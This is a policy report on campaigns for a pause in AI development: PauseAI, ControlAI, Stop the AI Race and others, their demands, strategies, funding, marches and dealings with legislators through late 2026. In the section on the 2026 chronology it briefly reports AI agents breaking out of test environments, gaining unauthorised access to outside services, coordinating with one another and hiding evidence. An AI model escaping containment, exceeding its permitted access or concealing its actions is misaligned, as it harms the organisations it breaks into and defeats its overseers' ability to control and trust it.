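# How campaigns for a pause in AI development try to turn public support into policy

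## The campaigns for a pause and the problem they share

Since the spring of 2023, several organisations, most of them small, have campaigned to get governments or AI companies to halt the development of more capable AI. Many of their members fear that a company will eventually build a system that nobody can control, and that it could kill everyone. In polls in several countries, majorities support slowing or pausing advanced AI. Yet by December 2026 no government had enacted a pause, and the campaigners disagree a good deal about what would lead a government to do so.

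A similar gap exists among people who already worry about AI. They seem to like the idea of a pause much more than they like PauseAI, the international volunteer network that campaigns for one. Many say they would like development to slow down, but few encourage others to join. This looks odd, because people who want a slowdown should presumably either back the organisation publicly or help fix whatever puts them off.

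One answer is that nobody can fix the problem. To act at all, an organisation has to choose a demand, decide what to work on first and word its leaflets, and each choice loses some people who supported the general idea. People who all tell a pollster that they favour a pause might object to a particular campaign for different reasons. One might want a treaty between governments but think it dangerous for the more careful companies to stop alone, because the careless ones would take the lead. Another might think today's models are harmless and prefer to pause later. A third might read a proposal to license every model with more than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and conclude that the campaigners aren't serious, because a single enthusiast can train a model that small. Others might just find placards embarrassing.

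Put that strongly, the answer would imply that legislatures can't pass laws, since every law has a specific text that somebody dislikes. If one organisation's version puts people off, ten organisations could propose ten versions that push in roughly the same direction, and some decent policy might result. The usual reply is a comparison with nuclear weapons. Nearly everyone would like a world without them, but most particular steps towards it would shift the balance of power without getting there, and the anti-nuclear movement arguably did more to stop power stations than warheads. (The world's stockpile has fallen to about a sixth of its 1986 peak, but the collapse of the Soviet Union probably contributed more to that than the protests did.) The comparison suggests that the version of a policy a campaign can win may differ from the version that would help, though it doesn't show that a popular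 idea can't become policy.

PauseAI leaders da Rui and Fournes argue in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that a movement cannot rally behind a hedged list of policy options and needs one clear demand that its members can defend. PauseAI's American counterpart, PauseAI US, describes its supporters in Idealist's *PauseAI US* listing as "all belonging to the 70% of Americans who want to Pause AI". That share of American adults would be well over a hundred million people, but only about 400 turned up when another group, Stop the AI Race, marched through San Francisco on a Saturday in July 2026.

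### Asks, pauses, bans and pacing

An *ask* is the specific thing a campaign demands of a named decision-maker. "Slow down AI" isn't an ask because it doesn't specify who should act or what action anyone could check. Financial Express reported in *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) that the campaign Stop the AI Race asks the chief executive of every major AI company to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major company in the world credibly does the same. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

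A *constituency* is a group of voters organised enough on an issue that politicians can identify them, count them and expect to hear from them again. *Salience* is how much an issue matters to a voter compared with other issues, whichever side the voter takes. AI has low salience for someone who would like it paused but votes on rent and health care. Two hundred people in one district who write to their representative about AI every month are a small constituency, and their letters give the representative a reason to care about them that poll results alone do not.

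Campaigners and journalists often run three proposals together.

A *pause* is a halt to developing more capable frontier AI, for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* describes the version proposed by Stop the AI Race's organiser. Companies would stop training larger and more capable systems, but existing ones, such as today's chatbots, would stay in use.

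A *ban on superintelligence* is a legal prohibition on building AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Other AI development would remain lawful, so a company could still build a better program for reading X-rays. A ban has no end date, and it might not affect what a company is doing this year, whereas a pause would stop the next big training run at once.

*Pacing*, a word that staff and leaders of AI companies used in 2026, means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. Companies would be pacing if, for example, they agreed to spend six more months testing each new model before training its successor. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants much more than pacing, and he seems to have been criticizing the idea when he introduced his own bill. In a press release that Orlando Advocate reposted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New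 Federal Agency*, he said that with a cliff ahead, "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal. You hit the brakes."

One proposal can combine these. Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. A person can also consistently support a ban and oppose a pause because they think current systems are safe enough to keep improving for a while. So a poll result on one of the three is weak evidence of opinion on the other two.

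### Who is campaigning

The rest of this report focuses mainly on eight organisations, which differ in what they ask for at least as much as in how they campaign.

| Organisation | Founded | Country | Ask | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | May 2023 | Netherlands, with groups in more than 15 countries | A pause on advanced general-purpose AI, under a binding treaty | Volunteer groups, lawful protest, contact with politicians |
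| PauseAI US | After the March 2023 letter | United States | A treaty to pause frontier AI until it is safe to proceed | Grassroots lobbying, petitions, demonstrations |
| ControlAI | 2023 | United Kingdom | A ban on superintelligence | Briefing legislators |
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | United States | A six-month pause (2023); a ban on superintelligence (2025) | Open letters, grants, policy work |
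| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 2000 | United States | An international halt to work towards superintelligence | Research, books, policy proposals |
| Stop the AI Race | By March 2026 | United States | Each major company to commit to pausing if the others do | Marches on company offices |
| StopAI | 2024 | United States | A permanent ban on superintelligence | Civil disobedience and protest at company offices |
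| Pull the Plug | End of 2025 | United Kingdom | Binding citizens' assemblies on AI | Interrupting industry events, marches |

PauseAI began with Joep Meindertsma, who put his job on hold in Utrecht and started with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels (PauseAI, *About Us*). The network registered a Dutch foundation in February 2024 (PauseAI, *Legal Information*). According to da Rui and Fournes, it has run on only a little money, under $600,000 over three years, for a community of some thousands of supporters and volunteers. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that its largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 letter inspired PauseAI's name.

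PauseAI US is separate from PauseAI, though people often confuse the two, and PauseAI's own site lists it among the national groups. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist, leads it. She founded it after the 2023 letter because, she writes in the Future of Life Institute's profile *Holly Elmore*, she saw something she could do that nobody else was trying. PauseAI US educates the public and lobbies elected officials for a treaty. Da Rui and Fournes say at the start of their essay that they are writing about PauseAI, not PauseAI US, which has different leaders and a different approach.

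Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded StopAI after a quarrel within PauseAI. Both had been involved in PauseAI and wanted civil disobedience that broke the law. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. StopAI says that it also removed both men, in 2025, and that its present leaders are committed to nonviolence.

ControlAI and MIRI mostly work without crowds. Da Rui and Fournes class both as policy organisations, which brief politicians and draft proposals, and say that PauseAI does not typically write policy. They argue that the two kinds of work depend on each other, because policy organisations supply the argument and volunteers supply evidence that voters care about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title fairly summarises his position.

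Stop the AI Race is mainly the work of Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025. The group asks company heads to agree to a pause on the condition that their rivals agree too. A chief executive could accept without giving up anything until then, which makes the demand easy to accept, at least in words. The group's website cites Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answering "I think so" when a Bloomberg journalist asked him about a collective pause in January 2026. As of the July march, the companies had not directly responded to the group's demand, according to Financial Express.

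Pull the Plug wants the British government to fund citizens' assemblies, which are juries of ordinary people who hear from experts, and to carry out whatever they decide. It doesn't ask for a pause. An assembly might choose one, or it might choose to protect illustrators' copyright and leave frontier models alone. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Frieda Lurken, who helped to found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, started Pull the Plug with Harry Atkinson, who used to work in film as a story editor. The group says on its *About Us* page that it is neither against technology nor anti-AI. It belongs in the table because it marches with PauseAI, and because people who want AI to slow down for quite different reasons are a large part of the public that all these organisations hope to reach.

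### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 midterms

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause, but the leading companies did not stop. PauseAI started in May, and for the next two years it mostly timed its protests to international AI summits. It protested outside Bletchley Park in November 2023, in thirteen countries before the Seoul summit of May 2024, and added Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo for the French summit of February 2025. The protests reached many countries but drew small crowds. PauseAI called its June 2025 protest outside Google DeepMind's London office its biggest yet, and Transformer put attendance at PauseAI's London protest that summer at a few dozen people.

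In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement against superintelligence, which moved attention from a pause on all frontier development towards a ban on one kind of system. The marches then grew somewhat. Early in 2026 PauseAI and Pull the Plug brought about 300 people to a joint march in London, or 500 by Pull the Plug's count, which included everyone who came to the discussion afterwards. Trazzi drew nearly 200 people in San Francisco in March and claimed it was the largest AI safety protest in American history. Financial Express reported about 400 people at his July march, while Hindustan Times reported more than 200, so all of these figures are best treated as rough.

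A run of accidents at the companies changed the campaigns' fortunes that summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It later acknowledged that they had also got into four other publicly available services. The models were agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and there were more than a thousand of them, according to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026). They had written to one another and tried to hide evidence of what they had done.

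Other companies reported similar incidents. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments run by outside firms and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after somebody misconfigured a test. Campaigners, who for years had asked the public to worry about systems that did not yet exist, could now point to real incidents involving named companies.

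In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, the number of new volunteers at PauseAI had already doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident, and it rose to 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, on the Croatian site srednja.hr, credits the same figures to the Guardian. PauseAI organised protests in London, Paris and Berlin. Laiba Rehman, a volunteer who helped organise the emergency protest, had put her astrophysics degree on hold. She told Huck, for *The people fighting back against an AI future*, that she cries about AI a few times a week.

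Sign-ups show that people are alarmed, but it's less clear how much else they show. On 17 September, Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco again, days after a month that had given the movement its most frightening material yet. Africanews (*Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*, 2026) counted dozens of people. The march was on a Thursday, which must explain some of the low turnout. Besides a pause and a global treaty, the marchers now also wanted the city's mayor and Board of Supervisors to declare a local AI state of emergency.

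By then, proposals to ban superintelligence had reached two legislatures. Sanders announced his plan on 3 September, and Walker (2026) covered it that day in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. NDTV noted at the time that the full text was not yet public, though some outlets date the bill to that day. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the legislation on 23 September. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, but it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A bill in the UK Parliament aimed at the same kind of ban, according to Perrigo (2026) in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

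In October, protesters across the United States rallied under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) describes their demands as a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation from Congress. They were asking for something like both a pause and an alternative to one.

In the midterm elections of 3 November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, which they take over in January 2027. The result improves the prospects for some kind of AI law more than it does for a pause. The leading proposals are federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, compulsory incident reporting and transparency rules, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026). Legislators had not settled on which of these to include in a final bill, and President Trump remained hostile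 to anything that might hold the industry back. In the first week of December a new group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign to halt all frontier development, with a seven-figure budget and the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s as its model. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that Congress is slow and that a pause would give it time to write good law. Pull the Plug had called a national march in London for 5 December. Its invitation, on the web page *Let People Control AI*, listed misinformation, surveillance, copyright and data centres among its reasons and did not mention extinction.

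### Three strategies and five disputes

There are three main views on how to turn poll majorities into law. PauseAI thinks campaigners should organise citizens behind one demand, because politicians who privately agree will not act until it is safe for them to do so. ControlAI and its allies would take a drafted ban on superintelligence directly to legislators and persuade them in person, without waiting for a mass movement. Many people in AI policy would start with smaller measures, such as audits and reporting duties, because they think policymakers will dismiss a campaign that opens by asking for a pause.

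Campaigners disagree on five points. The first is how much a poll majority influences legislators, who have to weigh it against everything else voters want. The second is whether anyone can write a legal definition of "pause" that covers dangerous systems but not harmless ones. The third is whether to ally with people who object to AI because of jobs or data centres, and which concern to raise first. The fourth is whether disruptive protest gains or loses support. The fifth is whether eight organisations with different demands help or hinder one another.

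## The case for organising citizens behind one demand

Da Rui and Fournes begin PauseAI's case with an imaginary meeting in Brussels, where an expert from ControlAI briefs a member of the European Parliament (MEP) on the risk of catastrophe from frontier AI. The briefing mostly convinces her, but she does nothing. Acting would antagonise an industry whose money her government wants, and would expose her politically while her colleagues wait to see which side was wrong. Her constituents write to her about other things, and she tells herself that some of them would have mentioned AI if it really mattered.

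Now suppose that for six months before the meeting, constituents had been writing to the MEP about AI, and seemed likely to remember it at the next election. The expert says the same things, but agreeing is now less politically risky for the MEP, because she can point to the letters when a colleague asks what she is doing. PauseAI wants to organise citizens to write such letters.

### Why a persuaded politician does nothing

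The essay's one real example comes from PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont told the organisers that she agreed with them but needed more public support. This is a single conversation, reported by people who were raising money to solve the problem she described. Asking for more public support can also be a polite way to avoid promising anything.

A co-founder of PauseAI's Australian group told a similar story in a comment under the essay. The volunteer spent about six hours drafting a first email to a politician, got a meeting, and heard from the politician's staffer that no constituent had ever raised AI. That seemed implausible, since four fifths of Australians in surveys were worried about AI's downsides, but the volunteer later decided that people can be worried without contacting their MP. This is slightly better evidence than Bricmont's remark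 because it concerns what the office had heard.

Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, explains politicians' silence by comparing them to fund managers. A manager who loses money in a year when everybody else does can blame the market and keep their clients, but one who loses money on an unusual bet takes the blame alone and the clients leave. Managers therefore copy each other, even when the unusual bet is better. A politician who supports a pause early takes the same kind of risk, which is smaller when a large, respectable crowd of voters already supports one.

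All this explains why a politician might not act, but politicians sometimes do act without organised public pressure. Another commenter pointed out that the American executive banned Fable, one of Anthropic's models, without any visible group of voters demanding it. Fournes conceded in reply that it is too strong to say policymakers won't act without a constituency. He argues more narrowly that they won't reach a binding, lasting, international pause without one, because that policy goes against both a rich industry and governments' wish to stay ahead. He adds that if one president imposes a ban overnight, another can lift it just as quickly.

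The essay mentions that countries agreed a moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency behind it, and attributes this to the fact that hardly anyone stood to make a fortune or gain a strategic lead from cloning people. This seems right, but it turns the theory into a claim about how much pressure is enough to outweigh a very large industry, and a story about one hesitant MEP is too little evidence to settle that.

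The *Theory of Change* on PauseAI's website instead says the core problem is that politicians lack information and haven't emotionally taken in the danger. The 2026 essay says the argument was fine but politicians had no incentive to act on it. Each diagnosis could be true of different politicians, but the two call for different campaign work. If politicians mainly lack information, a few dozen good briefings would help more than tens of thousands of emails.

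### Five conditions and one demand

Da Rui and Fournes think a pause has to be an international agreement, and that it needs five things:

1. a public mandate visible enough that leaders gain by signing;
2. enough agreement among experts and other elites that pausing is the responsible position;
3. enough political will in several major powers that staying out looks unattractive;
4. a technical and legal framework ready to use;
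5. the capacity to turn a sudden event into political action before attention moves on.

PauseAI claims to supply the public mandate, the international will and the readiness for a sudden event. It leaves influencing elite opinion and drafting policy mostly to experts and policy organisations.

The claim about international will is hard to believe at present. PauseAI had no organised presence in Asia when the essay appeared, and it does not include PauseAI US. One commenter thought the strategy was close to the best available but did not donate, mainly because American and Chinese companies build the frontier models while the volunteers live in Britain, France and Germany. The commenter guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to pass if the push started with American policymakers rather than Australian ones, but admitted having no evidence for the number. Australian volunteers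 replied that a country on decent terms with both the United States and China can make an offer that neither would accept from the other.

The website offers another possible answer, a second route to a pause through the supply chain. Nvidia designs virtually all the chips that companies use for training, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML. If any one of the three stopped, the whole industry would stop. ASML is Dutch, so a movement strong in Europe would at least be lobbying a government that could withhold those machines. The essay still focuses on the treaty.

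In the discussion under the essay, Fournes gives three reasons for having a single demand. The demand must be simple enough for thousands of people to advocate. A precise demand also makes the movement harder for other political actors to take over, since anyone can notice when it changes. And if a large movement is going to exist anyway, it might as well push for the most foolproof policy. He describes the pause as a tool, though, and says PauseAI's real product is a large group of voters who understand the risk and could also support red lines or an international AI agency.

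Holly Elmore, who now runs PauseAI US, made a fuller case for the slogan in 2023. She argued that legislatures write the laws, with all their compromises, and that an advocate's job is to make clear what the law is for. In her view, "Align AI" fails as a message because alignment (making an AI system pursue what its makers intend) takes too long to explain and people misunderstand it in dangerous ways. "Regulate AI" fails because it could mean many conflicting policies. "Pause AI" is short, and she thought it hard to misread harmfully. A pause would also shift the burden of proof from critics, who now have to show that a system is dangerous, to companies, which would have to show that it is safe.

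She also pointed out that slowness, usually a complaint about regulation, is the aim here. American federal agencies take 3.4 years on average to complete an environmental assessment for a large project, and a delay of that length would be very welcome to someone who expects disaster in five years. She worried most that the demand would become partisan. If Donald Trump adopted the slogan, she thought, half the country would quickly come to hate it. She didn't think campaigners could do much about that, except recruit so broadly that nobody could tie the movement to one party.

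In *Overton window shift amnesia* (2026), Elmore recalls with some satisfaction that experts in Berkeley told her three years earlier that a pause was all but impossible and that voters didn't care enough about AI for the polls to matter. The idea of a pause had become much more respectable by 2026, and the experts do seem to have been too confident. But much else happened in those three years besides advocacy, including a swarm of AI agents breaking into a company, so it is hard to tell from the change how much the advocates contributed.

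The strongest argument against building around one demand comes from Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He says people join movements for vague ideas and specific demands, and judge success by whether the movement wins the specific demand. When leaders change it, members feel betrayed and groups split. AI policy changes fast, so to be useful a movement will have to change its demands, and each change will hurt it.

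Da Rui and Fournes write that PauseAI would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one emerged. It's hard to see how that fits with Fournes's argument about takeover. A demand protects the movement from takeover because members won't give it up, but that means they won't give it up for a better policy either. Suppose that in 2028 governments offer continuous inspection of every large data centre in exchange for dropping the pause. PauseAI's leaders might think this a good bargain, but members who joined something with the word "pause" in its name might reasonably disagree. Making the movement hard to take over is a defensible choice, but it also makes the movement hard for its own leaders to steer, and Da Rui and Fournes write as if PauseAI could avoid that.

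### Organisers who train organisers

The plan for growth relies on what the essay calls recursive organising. A chapter leader teaches the people around her to do the work instead of doing it for them, and helps the best of them to lead in turn, so the campaign's capacity multiplies without the central office having to hire anyone. Ella Baker built parts of the American civil rights movement this way.

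PauseAI's German chapter, for example, starts a local group when someone in a city volunteers to lead it or when the chapter finds a leader through existing AI safety groups. A full-time volunteer plans the first event with the leader, travels there, and helps with leaflets and online publicity. After the event, the new group joins a monthly call with the others. The national chapter suggests meeting topics if the group wants them, and tries to make sure the group survives if its leader moves away. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that in the early years a group could collapse, and sometimes did, because one volunteer got busy or left.

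The essay draws on sociology to argue that people join campaigns through people they know. Its main evidence is Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign that brought volunteers, many of them northern students, to Mississippi to register Black voters. Everyone who applied believed in the cause, but the campaign was dangerous and some withdrew before it began. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their social ties to other participants and their earlier organising experience, and only a little in the strength of their conviction. The essay also cites Damon Centola's later work on how behaviour spreads, which supports the same claim. A person may pick up a fact from a stranger, but usually needs to see several trusted people take a risky public stand before taking one too.

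PauseAI concludes that it should invest more in local groups than in advertising. This is plausible for high-commitment members, but McAdam compared people who had already applied, so his finding is mostly about who follows through. A movement also needs applicants, and news and videos seem to have brought in many of PauseAI's. One software developer's career change, described in the comments, began with podcasts and then a recorded talk by Connor Leahy of ControlAI from PauseAI's first training conference. He joined PauseAI's online community and went to the second conference, in Brussels, where he met people who shared his worry for the first time. He then quit his job to volunteer full time.

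### What a politician can count

To explain why it organises citizens, PauseAI draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that political leaders take notice of a movement when it shows worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment.

*Worthiness* means that participants look serious and respectable, *unity* that they all say the same thing, *numbers* that there are many of them, and *commitment* that they visibly give something up for the cause.

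PauseAI has an answer to the objection that a mass movement would flood parliaments with badly argued letters. A representative who receives a hundred letters notes that a hundred people found out who represents them and took the trouble to write, whatever the quality of their prose. Experienced volunteers who meet politicians in person show the movement's worthiness, and its other supporters show its unity, numbers and commitment.

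PauseAI built a tool called Activoice that lets supporters send a personalised email to a representative in under a minute. Each national chapter keeps its own list of target politicians. The tool also gave PauseAI its first real figures on how many supporters took action.

By Tilly's standard, Activoice raises numbers and unity but shows little commitment, because each message takes only about a minute to send. A legislator's office can presumably tell. The volunteers' experience seems to favour the slower method. A director of PauseAI Australia writes that direct individual contact is what works, and in Tasmania a single letter was enough for an MP to offer a meeting. Activoice may be most useful for finding the few people in each district who are willing to do more than press send.

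### How PauseAI tries to stay on course

PauseAI's leaders worry about growing too fast nearly as much as about growing too slowly. Around the end of 2025, the organisation replaced a leadership group of roughly twenty volunteers, whose membership varied from meeting to meeting, with a small paid team under Fournes. It also became a federation. Every chapter adopts a charter, a mission statement, a set of public positions and a code of conduct. A chapter may add to these but not contradict them, and it decides almost everything else for itself.

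PauseAI's global organisation enforces its rules mainly through the PauseAI brand, which chapters use under a licence it can revoke. Chapters pass important press requests up to the communications director. The organisation also wants to own the web domains and social media accounts chapters use, so that a chapter that broke away would lose them, but it hadn't finished arranging this as of June 2026.

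Da Rui and Fournes list five ways in which the movement could fail or do harm, each with a sign to watch for.

| What could go wrong | Warning sign | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| People hear "the West pauses, China wins" | Advocates of the race quote PauseAI's own materials | Ask only for a binding treaty; build a presence in Asia |
| People take PauseAI for a movement against technology | The press writes "Luddites", or supporters use such terms themselves | Stick to one positive demand; keep away from general anti-AI feeling |
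| Newcomers or chapters pull the movement off its mission | Chapters' messages diverge from the core values | Charter, code of conduct, approved training material, revocable licence |
| Violent people attach themselves to it | Any group under the banner, or near it, advocates violence | Disown them publicly; refuse all alliance |
| PauseAI takes money that would do more good elsewhere | Its donations come from the same pool as other valuable work | Find new donors; scale back, or merge with others |

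They consider most of these reversible. The exception is violence, which they think would be catastrophic unless PauseAI reacted quickly.

They deserve credit for publishing the warning signs, because some are already visible. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half the people who join there care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. In April 2026, a man threw a petrol bomb at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He belonged to neither PauseAI nor StopAI, but Fortune (2026) described both groups as facing questions about the attack. It also quoted Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warning that people easily confuse campaigners for a pause with those who want to destroy technology by force.

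The brand licence is limited too, because it doesn't bind PauseAI US, which is outside the federation and works in the country that matters most. When the two organisations fell out, the global organisation had no licence to revoke and could only announce that it no longer endorsed PauseAI US, as the title of *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* states.

### The record

PauseAI has done a lot for an organisation that spent under $600,000 in three years. Twelve chapters joined its first federation-wide campaign, timed to the AI summit in India early in 2026, which produced thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. A later campaign about jobs led to an estimated 1,000 or more emails in France. The French chapter has over a hundred paying members and its own payroll, and the German one has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament. By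 November the German chapter had 15 local groups, and 153 professors had signed an appeal for an AI safety agreement, according to PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026).

About eighty people from fifteen countries came to the Brussels training conference in February. Eight MEPs attended the accompanying public event at the European Parliament, where Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the keynote.

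The British chapter had perhaps the most eventful year. By mid-2025 its largest protest had drawn fewer than fifty people, and its director, Joseph Miller, was running most of the chapter by himself. Over the next twelve months it got more than sixty politicians to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, showed a film about a Californian AI bill in Parliament, and proposed a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, where MPs can raise a subject but can't pass a law. It sent every MP a memo before the debate and drafted some of the speeches. It also asked MPs and peers to amend a cybersecurity bill so that the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, would be told about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways.

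Nearly all of this is campaign activity. People sent the emails, politicians listened and professors signed, which shows that PauseAI can now get people to act, something it couldn't do three years ago. But few governments did anything different as a result.

The best candidate is the letter to Hassabis, which complained that Google DeepMind had broken its public safety commitments. *Time*, which broke the story, established that the company hadn't given the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, the company did give it access to Gemini 3 Pro before release. The letter may have helped, but the company might have done so anyway, and nobody outside the company can tell. Even if the letter did help, it asked one company to keep a promise it had already made, which is a smaller request than asking the world to stop.

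The other candidate is a remark by Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament. At the February conference, he suggested extending the Act's code of practice towards conditional restrictions on development above certain levels of capability. That would be a real step towards a pause, but the suggestion is still far from becoming a rule.

### Money

Da Rui and Fournes wrote in June 2026 that PauseAI's money would run out in October. They estimated that $300,000 a year would keep the executive team going, about $1 million would let PauseAI grow as planned, and about $3.5 million would pay for five regional organisers and its first paid campaigns. Fournes puts the Future of Life Institute's 2024 spending at $17 million. In May 2026 the institute announced a $200,000 grant to PauseAI US, equal to a third of what PauseAI had spent since its founding.

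The smaller sums give a better sense of PauseAI's scale. At one point it reported that it had about €90,000 in the bank and had paid out a little over €40,000 in small grants to volunteers. In December 2025 it appealed for €21,000 to cover a year of stipends for ten volunteers, or €2,100 each.

When a volunteer asked in the comments what would happen after October, Fournes answered that PauseAI had just received a significant donation, which should last two more months. That would extend its funding to about the end of December 2026. There seems to have been no public announcement of longer funding since then. Fournes said that if the money ran out, PauseAI would go back to being a volunteer-run network.

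Chapters were still holding marches in November, but they now raise their own funds, so the marches are weak evidence about the central office. The British chapter costs about £100,000 a year to run. The global organisation paid for it until the end of June 2026, and a few weeks before that funding ended, the chapter had raised about £5,000 itself.

### Whether there is time

The premise most likely to fail is that the movement can grow fast enough. Da Rui and Fournes say it has to reach critical mass in two to three years. Fournes estimates a more than 80% chance that PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years with ten times its present resources, but he doesn't say how large.

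PauseAI UK estimates that attendance at its protests has doubled about every seven months. It imagines a march of a million people through Westminster that forces the prime minister to open negotiations. At that growth rate, attendance would rise from the 300 who marched in February 2026 to about 10,000 in three years, and would take almost seven years to reach a million. Prime ministers have ignored protests much larger than 10,000 people.

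It is unclear whether the doubling has continued. If it had, the London march in November 2026 would have drawn about 730 people. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported "hundreds", which fits both the trend and no growth. The comparison is also slightly unfair to PauseAI UK, which ran the November march on its own but had shared the February one with Pull the Plug. On 1 November, about 90 people came to the German chapter's rally at the Brandenburg Gate, or six for each of its local groups. Two weeks later, when Stop the AI Race announced rallies in about twenty cities, its own in San Francisco drew around 150 people, according to enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*.

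PauseAI doesn't expect steady growth to be enough, and the million-strong march in its scenario follows an AI disaster. Mark and Paul Engler, who write about nonviolent movements, call this kind of sudden opening a "moment of the whirlwind", when an event briefly brings in far more people than the movement has ever had, and only a movement that already exists can use them. PauseAI would therefore need enough organisation in place when the moment arrives, which is easier to reach than a million people.

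September 2026 was close to an ideal test. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon's resignation post passed 100 million views, and that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023 with far less response. PauseAI gained 681 new volunteers in the week of Coxon's warning, more than thirteen times the 50 or so a week it had been getting before the summer's incidents. Miller, handing out leaflets outside a London underground station, told the Guardian that it was the easiest leafleting they had ever done (report reposted by Formosa Deportiva).

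In an appeal titled "Crunch Time is Now", Fournes told supporters to drop everything and contact journalists and politicians over the next few days. He wanted Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, to call a summit on such a treaty. He also wrote that the existing organisations were "capacity constrained" and needed help. In June, when about 200 newcomers were arriving a month, PauseAI had said that they were already coming faster than it could take them in.

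When the opening came, PauseAI had groups in 17 countries but couldn't absorb the people who turned up, and no pause followed. Its leaders can blame a lack of funding, and they did predict that this would happen to an underfunded movement. A sceptic can say that the best publicity the cause has ever had produced only some hundreds of volunteers and a few modest marches. Both accounts fit the facts so far. Counting how many of September's recruits are still active in the spring would help to decide between them, since the method depends on turning people who sign up into organisers.

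PauseAI's own forecasts make the timetable harder still. In August 2026 PauseAI's *Into the endgame* warned that humanity would probably lose control, or see a large-scale catastrophe, with the next generation of AI systems. New generations have been arriving less than a year apart. If the warning is right, a movement that needs until 2028 or 2029 to reach critical mass will be too late for its main purpose. It has time only if the warning was too pessimistic. PauseAI can reply that it doesn't know which is true and that organised voters are useful in either case. That reply is strongest for modest laws. Two hundred persistent constituents in the right district might get a wavering legislator to vote for compulsory incident reporting next year, but a treaty that binds the United States and China would take far more, including some in countries where PauseAI has no chapter yet.

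## The case for taking a drafted ban to legislators

ControlAI thinks politicians do nothing because most of them have never heard the argument that AI is dangerous. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituency business, and nobody in the office has a free week to read about AI. Technology companies visit to talk about its benefits. If no one visits to talk about its dangers, the MP may be silent because they don't know the argument rather than because they fear standing alone.

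ControlAI therefore briefs legislators individually, asks them for a public commitment, and gives the willing ones a finished bill. It calls this the Direct Institutional Plan. If its guess is right, a good share of politicians should act after a single conversation, without many letters from voters. ControlAI has kept some numbers that can be used to check this.

### From a cold email to a signature

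ControlAI had no contacts in the British Parliament when it began in late 2024. García Martínez, who leads its work with UK parliamentarians, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she first looked for members with a known interest in AI. That was slow, so she switched to writing to everybody, and wrote again to those who didn't answer. She says nobody got angry, and some thanked her for persisting.

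She offered a 45-minute briefing, usually with a colleague. She estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. A staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!" One parliamentarian assured her that a company's board would stop any AI project that posed unacceptable risks, because that was the board's job.

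She advises against opening with the claim that AI could cause human extinction, because the politician will ask how, and a stranger from a campaign group has little authority to answer. Instead she hands over a one-sentence statement from 2023 that calls extinction risk from AI a global priority, along with its list of signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Once the politician has read the names, the conversation can turn to why these people are worried. At the end she asks the politician to sign ControlAI's own statement.

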